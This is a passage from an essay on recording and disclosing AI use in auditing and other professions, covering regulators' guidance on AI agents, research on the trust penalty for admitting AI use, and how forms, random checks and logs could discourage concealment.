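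An early mistake can also make the later steps misleading. The FRC warns that the model coordinating an agent may leave out part of the goal when it interprets the instructions, or lose track of the goal as the system compresses those instructions to save space. If the agent treats "Will these customers pay?" as "Have these customers paid before?", it may calculate everything correctly and still miss a customer who has just run out of money. An inspector might easily spot this mistake in a one-page plan but wouldn't find it by checking the arithmetic.

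The most useful things to record may be the agent's control points, where a person reviews its work, authorises an action or decides what it should do next. The FRC suggests that an agent could stop at a control point when an intermediate result is ready, before it takes a particular kind of action, or after a set time. The manufacturer's auditor might have four control points: the plan, the choice of invoices to exclude, the estimate of losses and the draft conclusion. For each one, the file could show what the agent proposed, what the auditor saw, what she decided and why.

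This gives more detail than task-level disclosure but is much shorter than a log of every prompt and answer. If the second entry showed that the agent proposed excluding 35 disputed invoices and the auditor approved the exclusion eight seconds later, the inspector would know which part of the full log to open.

The FRC has no general rule that auditors must record these decisions, although ISA 230 would cover any that involve a significant judgement. The guidance does suggest that an agent keep a record of its goal, current state and main intermediate outputs. This record is meant to keep the system's components working on the right task, but a firm that saved it could also give it to an inspector.

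Agents need some control points that don't depend on their own confidence. In the contract example, the tool refers a clause to a person when its confidence is low. But the FRC also warns that language models can sound confident when they are wrong. If the model that missed the refund in contract B had high confidence in its reading, it wouldn't have referred the clause to anyone. Too many control points would also be a problem, because an auditor who has to approve 200 actions in an afternoon will probably start approving them without reading.

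Firms should also keep the original instruction, even if they keep little else. In another of the FRC's examples, an auditor asks a tool to assess each of a company's internal controls separately and then combine the results. The auditor doesn't ask it to look for weaknesses that several controls share, so it may rate the whole system too highly. The tool may still have assessed every control correctly, so another auditor could find the mistake only by reading the instruction.

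### Whether AI has improved audits

The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) examined how Britain's six largest audit firms certify automated tools, with or without AI, and found that none formally measured the tools' effect on audit quality. The firms mostly counted how many teams used the more popular tools, and typically did so to manage software licences. Only two firms set out a tool's limitations in their certification templates, though others covered them in training.

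The firms supplied this information in 2024, when they were using generative AI for chatbots and similar aids but not to gather audit evidence. They planned to adapt their certification processes for AI, and may have improved their monitoring since. An executive at KPMG's British firm called measuring the tools' impact a "subjective matter", according to a news report reposted by CAalley. Some of that measurement is subjective, but a firm could take a random sample of finished audits, have another team examine the contracts the AI didn't select, and count the serious problems the AI had missed.

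The PCAOB has published little that would settle the question. In 2024 it asked mostly larger firms how they were using generative AI (Going Concern's *The PCAOB Asked Big Firms How They’re Using Generative AI*). The resulting publication contained no figures, according to *5 CFO takeaways from PCAOB’s generative AI spotlight*. In November 2025 Christina Ho, then a board member, said that firms needed clear guidance on documentation, quality control and validating AI models (Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances*).

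Recent inspection results look much better, but nobody has shown that AI is the reason. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, report that Deloitte and EY each had a 5% deficiency rate in Part I.A of their latest inspection reports, which covers the most significant deficiencies. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) puts the odds of such a shift by chance at 1 in 14,000. The article suggests that auditors may have changed how they work, or the PCAOB may have changed its inspection methods or become more lenient. It criticises the board for not explaining the improvement.

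In *FRC guidance on AI tools in audit engagements*, ACCA, another accountants' body, describes the British FRC's 2026 guidance as a statement of good practice, not a response to identified deficiencies in work involving AI.

The PCAOB now plans to focus on firms' systems of quality control instead of deficiencies in particular audits, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*. This approach could suit the oversight of AI tools, because one faulty tool can affect hundreds of audits and the firm keeps the evidence of its reliability in central records. A new council advising the board on inspections has AI and automation as one of its three subjects (Center for Audit Quality, 2026).

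The audit firm RSM US wants inspectors to examine whether auditors "exercised sound judgment in critical areas" and pay less attention to "documentation formalities" (Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks*). That is the right aim, but when an auditor has used AI, inspectors need documentation to tell whether the judgement was hers. They also need to keep opening individual files, because a firm's procedures can show that its auditors must read the board minutes but not that a particular auditor did.

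## Why people do not declare: the penalty for admitting AI use

An auditor who notes on file that a chatbot supplied her argument gives an inspector something useful to check, but the inspector and her colleagues may think less of her for it. In most experiments on the subject, people trusted or respected someone less after learning that the person had used AI. This gives people a reason not to declare AI use, though many also leave it out because they don't know they have to declare it.

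### What happens to trust

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona published the best-known experiments in 2025, a set of 13 with more than 5,000 participants. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that disclosing AI use lowered trust in every one. Students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned that the professor graded with AI. Investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted a graphic designer 20% less. Trust still fell when the disclosure said that AI had only proofread the text or that a human had reviewed its output. It also fell when disclosure was mandatory, according to the journal that published the work (OBHDP, *New article in OBHDP (May 22nd, 2025)*).

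*Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (University of Arizona, 2025) reports that trust fell furthest when someone else exposed the AI use, and concludes that being upfront may therefore be the better policy. That is good advice for people who expect others to find out, but people who are never caught lose no trust.

In a follow-up experiment reported in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), Schilke and Reimann asked 94 people to imagine working in a warehouse and showed them a letter dismissing a co-worker. Some saw that the managing director had drafted it with ChatGPT, and the rest saw only a loading symbol. Average trust in the director was 2.38 with the disclosure and 2.81 without it, a gap of 0.46 standard deviations (a measure of how widely ratings vary). With so few participants, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.87 standard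 deviations. A second experiment with the same design gave similar results, but it isn't an independent replication because the same two researchers ran it.

Participants found the director's way of working less typical and thought him less committed and less authentic. A dismissal letter probably makes this worse, because people expect a manager to put some effort into firing someone. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* reports far less criticism of people who used AI for practical or technical tasks than for social ones. An auditor who had AI match invoices to payments might lose less trust than the director did.

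### How colleagues judge AI users

Jessica Reif, Richard Larrick and Jack Soll of Duke University studied reputation at work in four experiments with 4,439 people. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Bownds, 2025) reproduces their abstract, and *People who use AI may pay a social price* (Dolan, 2025) describes each experiment.

In one study, 497 people imagined doing a task with either an AI tool or an ordinary software dashboard. Those who imagined using AI expected managers and colleagues to think them lazier, less competent and easier to replace. They also said they would be less likely to tell others which tool they had used.

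Their fears were realistic. Another 1,215 people read about employees who had help from AI, help from a colleague or no help, and rated the AI users as the laziest and least competent. This suggests that the penalty was at least partly for using AI, not just for needing help.

The penalty also depended on who was judging and what the task was. When 1,718 people acted as hiring managers, those who didn't use AI favoured candidates who didn't use it either, while frequent users preferred candidates who used it daily. In the last experiment, with 1,006 people, the penalty disappeared for a digital task that clearly suited AI. All these judgements were first impressions of strangers, and Reif expects that a colleague with a long record of hard work might be penalised less.

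In *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2025), 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins hospitals each received one of three descriptions of a doctor treating a patient with diabetes. The doctor used no AI, used it to verify a decision, or used it as the main tool for making one. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2025), 1,276 American adults saw advertisements for family doctors, some of which mentioned AI.

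| What people learned | What they rated | Fall in standard deviations | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A family doctor uses AI for administration | Trustworthiness | 0.26 | Reis and colleagues |
| A family doctor uses AI for diagnosis | Trustworthiness | 0.30 | Reis and colleagues |
| A family doctor uses AI for treatment | Trustworthiness | 0.32 | Reis and colleagues |
| A manager drafted a dismissal letter with AI | Trust | 0.46 | Schilke and Reimann |
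| A doctor used AI to verify a decision | Clinical skill | About 0.6 | Calculated from Yang and colleagues |
| A doctor used AI as the main tool for a decision | Clinical skill | About 1.5 | Calculated from Yang and colleagues |

Discouragingly, colleagues rated a doctor lower even when she used AI only to check a decision she had already made. The result for administration matters for disclosure rules because a doctor who used AI for paperwork lost nearly as much trust as one who used it for treatment, though paperwork has much less bearing on her medical judgement.

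Some loss of trust may be reasonable, since AI can make work worse and readers can't always tell. But *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025) found a penalty that the quality of the work can't explain. The study had 1,026 engineers review the same piece of code, according to CAMO, the Hong Kong research centre that published it. They rated the code's author 9% less competent if they believed that AI had helped. The penalty was larger for women and older workers. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites a similar study, in which readers judged a text to be equally good with or without an AI label but thought its author less qualified when it had one. The subtitle of *The AI Penalization Effect* (Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2025) indicates that the penalty may also affect people's pay.

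Not every study finds a penalty. In the news experiment by Prajod and colleagues, a one-line notice didn't measurably reduce trust. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) notes that disclosure in advertising had both positive and negative effects, and that the experiments it reviews had only American, Dutch and British participants. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* cites an experiment with research abstracts in which disclosure increased trust. Without disclosure, readers speculated about whether AI had written the text. Failing to disclose may therefore also reduce trust once readers suspect everyone of using AI.

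No experiment appears to have measured what happens to lawyers or auditors who declare AI use. Legal analysts took part in the Arizona experiments, but they were judging other people.

### Surveys of students and their peers

If admitting AI use is embarrassing, people may hide it even in an anonymous survey. *Underreporting of AI use*, by Yier Ling, Alex Kale and Alex Imas, points out that surveys of the same setting can differ by up to 40 percentage points in the AI use they report. The team asked 338 undergraduates at the University of Chicago about their own and their peers' AI use. About 60% said they used AI themselves, while the figure for their peers was 90%.

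The researchers suspect that shame explains much of the difference. They asked another 98 undergraduates about it. According to The Hechinger Report, some said that admitting to AI use was like admitting to being lazy or unable to do the work alone, and one thought students feared expulsion.

But students may also overestimate how many of their peers use AI, because they hear about it constantly and see it on other people's screens. Students have long overestimated how much their peers drink, for example. The question's wording could also matter. According to The Hechinger Report, 90% believed that "the average student" uses AI. If 60% of students used it, the average student would be a user, and nearly everyone could have been right. The University of Chicago instead describes the 90% as an estimate of how many peers use AI, which would make the two figures comparable.

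Results differ at other colleges. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) found only a small gap at Middlebury College in Vermont between students' own AI use and their beliefs about their peers' use. It also cites a study at Dartmouth College in which the gap depended on the task. There, 66.4% of students said they frequently used AI to explain difficult concepts, and they estimated that 72.3% of their peers did. For drafting essays, the figures were 17.0% and 63.4%.

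Concealment would produce a large gap for essays and a small one for explanations, since drafting an essay with AI is more embarrassing, but gossip about cheating would produce the same pattern.

Studies designed to reduce this bias don't settle the matter either. *Generative AI in Higher Education* cites one that estimated that 16% of university students had used AI in an exam or assignment without indicating it, compared with 69% who had used it for any university task. *Research: AI Cheating is Nearly 3x What Students Admit*, in the newsletter The Cheat Sheet, reports a Japanese study that found nearly three times as much cheating with ChatGPT when it questioned students indirectly as they admitted when asked directly. Even a perfect measure of what students hide from a survey wouldn't show what doctors or lawyers hide from overseers who can punish them.

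### Silence and honest uncertainty

People under-report AI use for two main reasons. They may know that a rule covers their use but omit it to protect themselves (strategic silence), or they may not know that the rule applies.

The trust experiments show that people have a motive to hide their AI use, but don't show anyone hiding it. Reif's participants came closer when they said they would be less willing to tell others. *Stuck in a Spiral* (2026) reports on interviews with 19 computing students, most of whom hid their AI use from classmates and instructors, some by closing browser tabs or dimming their screens. Eight felt comfortable telling close friends or people who used AI openly. The students felt guilty about hiding it, but guilt didn't lead them to disclose it. The strongest evidence from professionals still comes from ICML, which caught reviewers using AI after they had agreed not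 to.

The best evidence that people are honestly unsure what to disclose comes from computer scientists. For *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, Mohapatra and Pruthi asked 109 of them how necessary it was to disclose AI help with 21 research tasks, on a scale from 1 (no need) to 5 (always). The average answer was 2.95, and opinions varied widely. Respondents thought authors should usually disclose a hypothesis that AI proposed, sometimes disclose a section it drafted, and rarely disclose using it to search for relevant papers. The four main societies in the field all have disclosure policies, but none specifies which details a statement must include, so an author who reads one carefully could still leave out something an editor wants to know.

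Students face similar confusion. In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025), Imas describes the mixed messages they get from different teachers.

Some people fall between the two groups. Mohapatra and Pruthi cite a survey of 777 researchers, some of whom said they did not disclose AI use because they judged their own use appropriate or thought AI use had become normal. Such researchers may know the rule and feel no shame about their AI use, but not think the rule worth following.

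Journals and courts could find out whether people fail to declare AI use because they are unsure of the rules or because they fear the penalty by asking about each separately. The questionnaire in *Enabling and Inhibitory Pathways of University Students' Willingness to Disclose AI Use* (2026) has separate questions on whether the rules are unclear to students and whether others may judge AI users negatively. A journal could also experiment by listing the covered tasks on its form and, separately, warning authors of a check. If the list produced many more declarations, uncertainty was probably a large part of the problem. If only the warning did, authors were probably keeping quiet on purpose.

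### When concealment pays

A purely self-interested person declares AI use only if

cost of declaring < chance of being caught × cost of being caught

Suppose an auditor would lose 5 points of reputation by declaring that a chatbot supplied her argument, and 50 points if she hid it and her firm found out. The 50 points include any formal sanction and the extra distrust that comes from being exposed by someone else. If the chance of being caught is 4%, she loses an average of 2 points by hiding it (0.04 × 50), which is less than 5, so she hides it. Hiding it remains the better choice until the chance of being caught reaches 10%, where the average loss is also 5 points.

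She may face a larger penalty if she discloses more detail. A tool's name reveals little, but her prompts might show that she asked the chatbot a question an auditor should be able to answer. The numbers below are invented, like those above, and the penalty for being caught is still 50.

| What the rule requires | Cost of declaring | Declaring pays if the chance of being caught is above |
|---|---|---|
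| The tool | 5 | 10% |
| The task | 8 | 16% |
| The prompts and answers, for every reader to see | 15 | 30% |
| The prompts and answers, kept on file | 1.75 | 3.5% |

The last row is so low because hardly anyone sees a kept record. If an inspector opens one file in 20, the auditor has a 5% chance of losing 15 points, an average loss of 0.75. The time she spends saving the record is worth perhaps another point. At a 4% chance of being caught, she loses slightly less by keeping an honest record than by concealment, even though the record contains as much as the published version.

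The effect of a more detailed disclosure depends on how the person used AI. The clinicians in Yang's experiment marked a doctor down less than half as much for verifying her decision with AI as for using AI to make it. A notice that names only the tool doesn't distinguish between these uses, and readers may assume the worst in both cases. Prajod and colleagues cite research suggesting that people take the label "AI-generated" to mean that no human supervised the work. More detail can therefore help a careful user, but it is riskier for someone who copied the chatbot's answer.

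The calculation also leaves out conscience. The auditor may not mind leaving a space blank at all, but if telling a direct lie would trouble her as much as losing 4 points, lying to conceal her AI use is as bad for her as losing 6 points in total. She then declares it, even though the chance of being caught is still 4%.

### Forms, exemptions and checks

This is the best argument for a form that everyone must complete, including people who used no AI. With such a form, as with BMJ's compulsory question, people who used AI can't leave it out without giving a false answer. If the form lists the tasks that count, it also reduces honest uncertainty about what to declare. High rates of declaration are possible, at least among computer scientists. Mohapatra and Pruthi found disclosures in 40% of the papers accepted by one conference with a disclosure policy and 64% of those submitted to another.

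A universal disclosure form probably won't remove the stigma. Schilke and Reimann found a penalty even when disclosure was mandatory. In an additional experiment by Reif's team, telling people that AI use was common in a workplace didn't significantly soften their judgements, according to Neowin's *Using generative AI at work makes co-workers question your competence, study claims*. Familiarity with AI may help more, since frequent users judged other users less harshly. *Inspired or entitled?* (2026) argues that AI use will reveal less about a colleague as it becomes standard practice.

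Neutral wording might also help, since "Which of these tasks did AI help with?" sounds less like an accusation than "Did you use AI to write this paper?" But Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Social Desirability Atlas* that techniques for getting honest answers to sensitive questions can confuse people or make the subject seem more sensitive. No published trial appears to have compared different wordings of an AI disclosure form, so a journal should test its wording before relying on it.

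Exempting trivial uses, such as a doctor using AI for paperwork, spares people a penalty for disclosures that overseers don't need. But if nobody has to declare grammar checks, every remaining declaration implies more substantial use, so the penalty for declaring may grow. The exemption also gives people who want to hide substantial use an excuse to call it editing.

Random checks raise the chance of being caught. If a journal asked 20% of its authors for their drafts and chatbot conversations, and these revealed half of the concealed uses, the chance would be 10%. With a penalty of 50 for being caught, the expected penalty for concealment would then be 5, the same as the penalty for declaring. The journal could instead raise the penalty for being caught to 125, which would give the same expected penalty at a 4% chance. That would take less work than random checks, but it would be harsh on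 an author who had misunderstood the rule.

Schilke and Reimann suggest that strict enforcement with AI detectors could motivate people to comply. Detectors are a poor choice for this, because they are more likely to flag polished English than a conclusion that came from AI. ICML's hidden phrases were more reliable, but they measured how many reviewers broke a rule, not whether more would have followed it if they had known they might be checked. Authors respond to how likely they think they are to be caught, so a journal would also have to tell them about its checks.

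### Logs that take the choice away

An employer can avoid relying on staff to declare their AI use by providing an AI tool that records every prompt and answer. An auditor who uses the tool then doesn't have to work out whether her use counts as something to declare, or decide whether to declare it.

The privacy objection to sharing chatbot logs is that people think aloud in them. A log may contain a doctor's foolish question, a lawyer's doubts about her client or an auditor's mistaken first theory. It may also reveal private facts unrelated to the decision, such as an employee's need for spelling help because of dyslexia. Patients and clients also appear in these conversations, without having agreed to a second record of their affairs.

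The surveillance objection is that an employer could misuse the log. A manager could count prompts and treat a high number as a sign of laziness, or a low one as a failure to use software the company paid for. If managers share the bias that engineers showed in Acar's experiment, women and older workers would suffer most. Unlike a random check, a log also collects everything from everyone, including the many people with nothing to hide.

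These objections concern the quality of the record as well as the people in it. Suppose the auditor expects to lose 15 points if her manager reads her prompts. If she uses a chatbot on her own phone, nothing appears in the firm's log, and with a 4% chance of being caught, her average loss is only 2 points. She will use the phone for the questions that matter and the official tool for grammar, so an inspector who opens the log will find only harmless requests.

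A firm can reduce that incentive by letting only inspectors and a small internal review team open the logs, and only to answer a question about a particular audit. It could forbid managers to use the logs in performance reviews, show employees who has opened their logs, and delete the logs when the audit file expires. To test this, it could give managers access in some offices and not in others, then compare how often staff ask the official tool for help with difficult judgements.
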